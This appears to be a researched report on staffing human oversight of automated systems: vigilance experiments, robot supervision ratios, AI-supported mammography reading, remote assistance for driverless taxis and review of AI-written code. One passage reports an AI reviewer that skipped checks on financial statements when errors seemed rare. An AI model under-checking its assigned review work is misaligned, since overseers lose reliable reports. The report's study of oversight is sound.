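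Some students saw their accuracy score during each pause in the task, and others got no feedback. In the first experiment, with 595 students and a nine-minute task, sensitivity fell by 0.60 on a standardised scale without feedback and hardly at all with it. Part of the benefit came from a jump in performance after the first score. In the second experiment, with 99 students and an 18-minute task, sensitivity fell by 1.09 without feedback and by 0.40 with it.

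The third experiment used nearly the same task with 281 students at a different university, and feedback made no difference. These students performed better overall, and Robison and colleagues suspected that differences in cognitive ability between the groups explained the result. An organisation should therefore test feedback on its own overseers before relying on it. To score overseers during live monitoring, the organisation would also need to know the right answers, which is one reason to plant known errors in the work.

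These experiments support interrupting a watch, but an employer cannot set a rota from an 18-minute test on students. None of them compared eight-hour shifts with twelve-hour ones, or rotated people between monitoring and other jobs.

### Supervising several machines at once

Supervising several machines is less monotonous than supervising one, but operators must divide their attention. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment lost the most time when they failed to notice that a drone needed help. More recent experiments suggest that the number of machines, the interface and the operator's experience all affect how well people cope.

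Operators may not feel overloaded when their performance drops. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes experiments in which the number of drones per operator changed. When it changed by four, accuracy showed no clear pattern, and measured workload stayed the same or fell after an increase. When it changed by eight, large increases lowered performance and large decreases slightly improved it, but the differences in workload largely disappeared. A company that sharply increases the number of systems each operator oversees in one step should therefore check operators' performance as well as ask them how busy they feel.

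A person can also be assigned more robots than they attend to. *HORUS* (2025) compared ordinary remote control of a robot team with a mixed-reality interface, which overlays information about the robots on the operator's surroundings. People using ordinary remote control often dealt with one robot at a time, while those using the new interface tended to send robots to search different areas. Overall workload was almost identical, at 2.48 and 2.43 on a five-point scale. The new interface appeared more mentally demanding and less frustrating, but individual scores varied too widely for much confidence in either difference.

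Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a single simulated robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. Participants could give the robot a new waypoint, a place to head for, when they thought it was in difficulty. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they made decisions. The same robots could therefore create different amounts of work depending on who is on duty, so it is risky to apply a ratio of robots to operators measured with expert staff to new recruits.

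The task matters at least as much. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long a person spent helping one robot with each of four tasks, and uses these times to estimate how busy an operator with ten such robots would be. The last column of the table extends the estimate to the number of robots that would keep an operator busy 70% of the time. Several studies found that performance deteriorated above that level.

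| Task | Robot running time | Operator's time | Utilisation with ten robots | Robots at 70% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 seconds | 21 seconds | 8.5% | 82 |
| Mouse | 1,909 seconds | 45 seconds | 23.6% | 29 |
| Test tube | 1,365 seconds | 42 seconds | 30.8% | 22 |
| Brush | 1,030 seconds | 23 seconds | 22.3% | 31 |

The estimated limit varies almost fourfold between tasks. Nobody tested an operator with ten robots, let alone 82, and the paper acknowledges that average utilisation does not limit how many robots need help at once. It proposes staggering the robots' work cycles and pausing only the robot that needs help, but does not measure the benefit.

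These experiments do not support any general ratio of operators to machines. They were short and used simulators or small robot teams, and an operator who copes with eight drones for an afternoon may not cope with them every day for a year.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the "low-prevalence effect". This is a problem for reviewers who check individual AI outputs, even though they do not have to watch a screen for hours, because errors become rarer as a system becomes more reliable.

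In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. A larger disk, the target, appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. According to Klein and Feltmate, when targets were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. People were more reluctant to report anything when targets were rare.

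A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each output arouses some degree of suspicion in a reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes a cut-off. Suspicion varies from case to case, but on average a faulty output arouses more than a sound one. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and *p* the share of outputs that are faulty. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally and suspicion follows a normal distribution, the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes is:

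cut-off = d ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d

The cut-off is measured from the average for sound outputs. With *d* fixed at 2, so that the reviewer's ability never changes, the results are:

| Outputs that are faulty | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who wanted to make as many correct decisions as possible would let through nine in ten errors. Real reviewers are probably not this lenient, partly because they rarely know the true error rate. Still, the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer whose job is to find rare errors.

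An organisation can ask for a lower cut-off, but this takes more staff time. If it considers a missed error 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off at an error rate of 1% is the same as it would be at 50% if the two mistakes were equally bad. Among 10,000 outputs, the reviewer would then catch 84 of the 100 errors instead of 10, but would also reject about 1,570 sound outputs. A three-minute second look at each rejected output would add about 83 hours of work.

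The same mechanism may explain part of the vigilance decrement. People often start a watch expecting more targets than there are, and report fewer as they learn how seldom targets appear. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* also found that 56 people grew more cautious about reporting targets over time when targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images, although they also became worse at telling targets from other images. Overseers of a new AI system could similarly become less inclined to object over months as they see how rarely it fails.

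Skipping checks can also be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-drafted financial statements. The reviewer was told that checking one line took three minutes and that a missed error would waste ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of statements contained an error. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted. It caught 32% of planted errors with one check, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

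An AI model's behaviour is weak evidence of how people behave, but the arithmetic applies to any reviewer. At one error in 1,000 statements, checking every statement is worthwhile only if a missed error would cause a loss equal to at least 450 hours of work. A manager who wants every output checked at that error rate must therefore either believe that errors do that much damage or have a legal reason for checking.

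### What reviewers catch in AI-written text

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. They missed factual errors and missing information at about the same rate. AI reviewers, by contrast, had particular trouble noticing what a clinical note had left out, so adding an AI reviewer would not necessarily catch the errors that doctors miss.

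Detection rates this low mean that sampling needs far more staff. If one output in 1,000 contains an error, reviewers who catch every error need to check about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding one. That rises to 9,000 if they catch a third of errors and 12,000 if they catch a quarter. At three minutes per check, the work takes 450 to 600 hours instead of 150. If real errors are rarer than planted ones, the low-prevalence effect could increase the hours further.

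People may become worse at catching errors as they get used to a mostly reliable system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own reasoning. When the system later made mistakes, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious ones. Spatola's summary gives no sample sizes or detection rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

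Spatola also argues that time pressure and productivity targets encourage people to accept outputs routinely. Stanford University research that Spatola cites found that explanations from the AI reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to look closely. A fair test of reviewers would therefore take place under normal deadlines, after weeks of mostly correct outputs. Testing them on their first day probably gives too favourable a result.

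### The Swedish trial that cut radiologists' readings by 44%

The best evidence that AI can safely reduce human checking comes from breast cancer screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram because each misses some cancers, but many countries have too few radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed only one reader.

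Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the trial's design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Women attended ordinary screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and very few opted out. After each examination, the image archive randomly assigned it to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The radiologists knew which group an examination was in, but the women and the staff who took the images did not.

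In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the image without them. It flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists always made the final decision and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

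An early safety analysis of the trial, published after about 80,000 women had taken part, found 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported readings and cancers for all the participants. The most important result came from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which counted interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled screening. A rise in interval cancers would have suggested that the single readers were missing more cancers.

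| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

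With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with no significant increase in false positives. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89 in the group screened without AI. According to ecancer's announcement of the results, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

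The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish a reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, describes the fall as non-significant. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the result narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that halving the number of readers for most women did not make screening much less safe. It is less certain that the change made screening safer, although the higher sensitivity is encouraging.

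### Why the trial succeeded where laboratory reviewers struggled

The program was good at identifying examinations where a second reader would be useful. In the early analysis by Lång and colleagues, only 7% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10, but these contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, or one for every 14 examinations. Among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, about one in 5,000. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, reading this group once took roughly 100 hours for each cancer found.

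Lång and colleagues planned to make use of the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists saw the risk scores, and the researchers expected that knowing cancer was unlikely would lead them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images, while knowing it was likely would lead them to miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This is a clever use of a human weakness, but it depends on the score being right. A cancer with a low score goes to a single reader who has been told that cancer is unlikely, so the interval-cancer results were essential for checking whether such cancers were being missed.

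A large reduction was also possible because standard reading used 2.07 readings per woman, including those at consensus meetings. AI-supported reading used 1.15, or 44% fewer. Every woman still had at least one human reader, so the reduction could not have been much more than half. A benefits office with one reviewer per decision could cut its checks by 44% only by leaving many decisions unchecked, which MASAI did not test.

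The radiologists were also specialists. Of the 16 who took part, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The study did not test what would happen if a hospital used AI to replace experienced readers with junior ones.

Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they regularly went back to reading without AI. This was good trial design, and it may also have helped them maintain their skills. The trial ran for about 20 months, far longer than any laboratory experiment described here, but it cannot show how radiologists would perform after 20 months of reading only with AI. Lång and colleagues warn that success could lead to over-reliance.

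Other studies found similar results, with somewhat smaller reductions in workload. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper cites non-randomised research in which AI-supported screening reduced reading work by 34% and found 17% more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because randomised trials have tested AI in both. Each is a narrow task with a clear question and, eventually, a reliable answer. An overseer who must judge whether an AI agent's plan is sensible has neither a clear question nor a reliable answer to check against.

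The staff saving is also less certain than the fall in readings, because nobody timed the radiologists. For the early analysis, with about 40,000 women in each group, Lång and colleagues estimate that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months to read the AI group's examinations than the control group's. The AI group's readings could have taken longer because the reader was alone or had marks to examine, but they would have had to take 79% longer to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely.

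That estimate leaves out some work. The program failed to score 0.8% of examinations, which went back to standard reading, and a hospital would need to keep enough capacity for double reading in case the program stopped working. Updates also create work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of the program gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version MASAI used. The two versions were almost the same for interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but someone has to check that before it changes which women get a second reader. Lång and colleagues say hospitals would need a system to monitor the program's performance, and the 44% does not include the staff to run it.

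## Operating records of driverless car fleets

A driverless taxi may need human help at any moment, whereas hospitals can schedule the reading of mammograms. The companies that run driverless vehicles use request-driven oversight in ordinary service, and some fleets are now large enough to show what happens when many vehicles need help at once. Much of the public information dates from early 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven of these companies. They described their procedures in useful detail in replies such as *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), but withheld most of the figures that would show how much work their staff do.

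### How a car gets help from a person

In remote assistance, a person in an operations centre gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle's software continues to drive, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, explained its version of remote assistance in a letter to Senator Markey dated 17 February 2026.

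When a car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a request, sometimes even when its confidence is high enough to proceed. An assignment system finds a free agent in a shared pool who is certified for that type of request. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, and the software checks the advice against current road conditions before accepting or rejecting it. The agent then returns to the pool, and their next request may come from any other car.

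Waymo says its cars get an answer from a human agent within seconds on average, and that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves its own question before the agent replies. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how often cars depend on people, although agents may still spend time on questions that the software resolves.

Some requests are only to check whether a car is clean or empty, while others are for a path around an obstacle. An Event Response Team of senior agents, all in the United States, handles the hardest work. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. For example, after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The student reported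 minor injuries.

Waymo's agents do not drive cars remotely. Specially trained agents can use a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets its staff drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, which can save waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides more than 400,000 rides a week. They work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one centre fails, the others take over its requests. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Even at the longer delay, a round trip takes only half a second, so the wait for a free agent and the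 time the agent needs to think about the question probably matter far more.

### Why 43 cars per agent is a misleading figure

Waymo keeps its operator ratio confidential. The newsletter *AV Market Strategist* estimated it at about 43 vehicles per agent by dividing the fleet size by the number of agents on duty, according to the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen (2026). The arithmetic is correct, but the result is easy to misread.

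The 3,000 vehicles include any that are charging, under repair or parked, and most of these are unlikely to need an agent. Each agent therefore supports fewer than 43 working cars on average. Agents do not watch particular groups of cars, although the word "ratio" might suggest that they do. The 70 agents hold different certificates, so only some of them can answer a difficult request.

The figure also counts only the agents on duty at one time. With the coverage factor of 5.25 calculated earlier, keeping 70 agents on duty takes about 370 employees, or one for every eight vehicles. That total excludes the staff who talk to passengers, the roadside crews and the people who train and check the agents.

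Staff time per trip is a more useful measure. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 trips. If agents spend at most 70% of their time on requests, the average trip can take up no more than 74 seconds of it. That average could come from long conversations after collisions on a few trips or quick questions on nearly all of them, and Waymo has not published data showing which.

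Ratios for other fleets vary widely:

| Fleet | Vehicles per agent | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | Newsletter's estimate |
| WeRide, China, 2025 | 40 | WeRide |
| WeRide, 2024 | 10 | WeRide |
| Pony.ai | 20 | Elektroniktidningen, citing the newsletter |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 | Elektroniktidningen |

WeRide (2026), a Chinese company with 1,125 driverless taxis worldwide, attributes its improvement from 10 to 40 vehicles per agent to a better remote assistance system and software that handles more unusual situations. It presents the change to investors as a saving in labour costs. Companies may also count vehicles and agents differently, so the small gap between WeRide's and Waymo's ratios is weak evidence of a real difference.

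The Saudi figure is more informative because the same company reports 40 cars per agent in China. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need 25 agents on duty at the Chinese ratio and 333 at the Saudi ratio. A company that used its domestic ratio to plan a launch abroad could therefore hire less than a tenth of the staff it needed. The low Saudi ratio may partly reflect unfamiliar roads or local rules. A small fleet also needs someone on duty even if its cars rarely request help.

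### Shifts, breaks and training

The companies were more open with Markey about working conditions. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has the longest shifts.

| Company | Working time | Breaks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | Courses, shadowing and supervised practice |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours on site, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Course lasting several days, simulations, then supervised work with real vehicles |
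| Motional | Not stated | Not stated | About 60 days |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Classroom and driving practice, then simulated cases |
| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts | Agents can log out when tired | Certification for each type of request, repeated every six months |

Aurora's pattern averages 42 hours a week. Two shifts cover a whole day, so agents hand over only twice in 24 hours. Waymo's example shifts run from 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am, and each overlaps the next by an hour. The overlap adds three hours of work per post each day but gives agents time to finish cases and pass on information.

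May Mobility's breaks add up to 80 minutes, or 16% of the time its agents are on site. If someone else has to cover those minutes, and the coverage factor of 5.25 does not already allow for them, the factor rises to about 6.3. The breaks are a considerable expense, but they limit continuous work to 75 minutes. Aurora instead relies on fatigue training, time off for tired staff and a promise not to punish anyone who reports fatigue.

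The vigilance experiments do not show which arrangement is safer. The best evidence would be the share of agents' answers that were wrong in each hour of a shift. The companies log their agents' sessions, so they could probably calculate this, but their letters do not include it.

Checking agents' work also takes staff. May Mobility records agents' screens, and its managers watch some of them during live shifts. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week and takes agents off duty for coaching if they lack knowledge. If a Waymo agent makes a mistake, the company withdraws the agent's certificate until the agent has completed further training. Waymo's team leads hold monthly coaching sessions, and the company judges agents on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could encourage agents to rush.

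When agents need 60 days of training, as at Motional, a company cannot wait until a surge begins to hire more. The training also makes turnover expensive. If a quarter of the staff left each year, a post with 5.25 employees would need about 79 days of training a year to train their replacements.

Motional also reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% by March 2026. This is good evidence that its software now handles a common problem without help, but it does not show how far the total workload fell.

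### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It sometimes asks an agent to confirm that the car can go, and waits for an answer. During San Francisco's power outages, some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began to call cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power. An hour later, its press team told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the service was still running, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo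 crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or bring them back. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana texted Lurie that all the locations were clear. The service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

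Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. This total includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers' behaviour and ordinary traffic, as well as those caused by dark traffic lights. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were fewer than 64.

Cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully that day, according to a Waymo statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Driving ability was therefore only part of the problem. Waymo blamed a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation.

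Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many agents were on duty. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and 70 agents had taken 30 seconds per answer, they would have cleared the queue in about six minutes. A longer backlog suggests that cars asked again at one dark junction after another, that each answer took longer, or that only some agents could help. A company that plans for one request per vehicle could therefore badly underestimate a surge. Agents also come from a worldwide pool, so a surge in San Francisco may delay answers to cars in Phoenix.

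The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian news site's summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports that the calls lasted almost three hours in total and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's filing mentions only two cases in which emergency crews moved cars themselves. That count excludes time lost on the phone or behind a stationary car.

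Waymo has since added an alert that tells staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars more context and reduces requests. An incident team works around the clock, with more than 100 specialists available to support it. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had strengthened its surge staffing but gave no numbers, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

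Reducing unnecessary requests is sensible, but marking blackout areas helps only with blackouts. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that companies could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiment described earlier, wants federal rules to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

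Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, described a more general safeguard to Markey. It monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more agents, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of cars available to passengers. Reducing the number of cars works whatever the cause of a surge in requests, provided the company acts before the queue builds up. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests began to exceed what its agents could handle.

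### Crews on the street

When remote advice cannot get a car moving, someone has to go to it. Waymo has its own roadside team and local towing partners, but according to Blasting News it declined to say how often they intervene. Police officers or firefighters had moved its cars in at least six emergencies by March 2026. In one case, on a motorway in Redwood City, a highway patrol officer drove the car away about 30 minutes after the call. San Francisco's head of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the March hearing that first responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance.

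This moves part of the cost of oversight to the public. It also makes Waymo's staffing look leaner than it is, because police officers and firefighters are not counted in any ratio of cars to agents. According to GSMinfo's summary, Cummings puts the average time to resolve a hold-up at about 20 minutes, which is as long as 40 requests of 30 seconds each.

Roadside help for driverless cars can be slow. During floods in Atlanta in May 2026, a passenger whose car got stuck three times was told that the estimated wait for roadside support was 54 minutes, according to the newspaper AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A car with a human driver collected her after about 20 minutes, and the driverless car eventually left without a tow.

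The passenger also said that an agent had twice reversed the car remotely, which appears to contradict Waymo's letter. The letter mentions a car that backed up during a remote assistance session, so she may have seen the software carry out an agent's suggestion, which would be hard to distinguish from remote driving from the back seat.

### When the agent gives the wrong answer

Remote staff can give a wrong answer even when there are enough of them and queues are short. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. The car stopped and sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to preliminary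 findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody was hurt.

The car had correctly stopped and should have kept waiting, but the agent's wrong answer led it to commit a violation, even though the correct answer was presumably visible in the images. The NTSB has not yet established why the agent was wrong. Possible causes include haste, a poor view and a long run of harmless questions.

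Every company told Markey that its software can reject unsafe advice. This protection probably works best when an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It works less well when an agent answers a factual question, because the software sends these questions only when it is uncertain and so has little basis for rejecting the answer. A second agent could confirm any answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus. That would double the staff time for those requests, but they should be a small share of the total.

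More agents would not have prevented all such violations. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents. The NTSB later began investigating another incident, which occurred on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### Senator Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

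The most important finding in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is that all seven companies it investigated refused to disclose how often their vehicles need human help. The office argues that the public needs this information to judge how autonomous the vehicles are.

Waymo and May Mobility replied that the figures are commercially confidential. May Mobility added that companies do not measure requests in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number is not a useful measure of its software's performance, partly because most requests resolve on their own, and said that requests per mile have fallen over time.

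These objections to comparing raw totals are reasonable, but companies could still report, under a common definition, how many requests human agents answered per 1,000 miles and how long the answers took. Without both numbers, nobody outside a company can calculate whether it has enough agents. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, so it should be able to report both.

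Markey also criticised the communication delays. The average one-way delay was shortest at May Mobility, at 100 to 140 milliseconds, and longest on Motional's link from vehicle to agent, at 300 milliseconds. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. His office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

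The companies have the stronger argument. They do not rely on an agent to avoid a collision, and most of the time between request and answer is not transmission time. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds would matter more for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely. For the others, the time requests spend in a queue deserves more attention, and Markey's comparison of delays does not include it.

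Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because road rules differ between the two countries, and it also warns of weaker data protection. Waymo replied that it trains these agents on local American road rules, tests them on each task and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States.

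His office linked the school-bus error to this concern by asking whether the agent had a US licence. But the agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. Error rates for each centre would be much better evidence on whether location or licensing matters.

### California's response-time rules

California's rules focus on how quickly companies respond to the emergency services. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, adopted new regulations in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

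Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.8*, companies must keep a dedicated emergency line open whenever their cars are on public roads. Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Emergency crews beside a car must be able to reach such staff just as quickly through the car's voice link. The staff must also be able to immobilise the car or get it moved. If officials send an electronic order to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

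The phone line should not need many people. If the 31 calls during the San Francisco power cut had arrived at random over five hours and each had taken five minutes, about one caller in 11 would have waited longer than 30 seconds with two people answering. With three, about one in 77 would have. Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 16 employees, which a company with thousands of cars can afford.

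Moving the cars is harder, and the rules set no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves. Companies must report "immobilisations", including how long each lasted and whether several cars stopped at once. But the Assembly's overview defines these as stops in a traffic lane that end with someone retrieving the car or driving it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, then drives itself away once an agent answers, would not count, so most of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would be missing from these reports.

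The city's transport agency, SFMTA, had noticed a similar gap in the draft rules and asked for monthly reports on how many emergency calls reached a suitable person within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. These reports would cost little to produce and show whether the limit is met on the worst days as well as on average days.

California now requires remote assistants to have training, certification and a driving licence. The state's DMV told the Assembly's committee that it accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can continue to use staff in the Philippines. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can also limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed when safety requires it. Before the new regulations, its only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit.

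State senator Dave Cortese's Senate Bill 1246 would go further by setting specific ratios for remote operators, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Inspectors could check a ratio easily, but WeRide's experience suggests that the right ratio can differ more than tenfold between places. A limit on how long cars wait for an answer would account for the actual workload, and companies could meet it with more staff or better software.

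### Incidents later in 2026

Waymo's cars continued to have trouble in unusual conditions. On 4 July, some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Remote advisers cannot recharge a car, so a company needs either people to collect stranded cars or a reliable way to bring cars in before they run out.

On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during heavy rain after several cars had blocked junctions, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported. This was at least the second time in a year that stalled cars had led it to suspend service there. Pausing is a legitimate way to match demand to available staff, but passengers lose the service when other transport may also be disrupted.

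Driverless cars have also made mistakes on freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways and that the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that on 20 November the company also recalled its taxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic.

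The passenger in Atlanta described a similar failure, in which her car drove into a flooded road at normal speed, apparently without recognising the danger. Extra agents would not help when a car never sends them a request, so Waymo has to improve its software or add a person or automated monitor that can spot the danger independently. California will lift the freeway ban once Waymo shows it has corrected the faults.

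## Records from code review, AI agents and content moderation

Software companies keep much better records of human oversight than driverless car companies have published. Programmers and AI tools normally submit changes to a company's code in a "pull request", which a colleague checks before the changes become part of the product. The system that handles these requests logs who reviewed each one, when, and whether they commented. AI tools now write much of the code, so the logs show what happens to output review when the volume of work grows faster than the number of reviewers.

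### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

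The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
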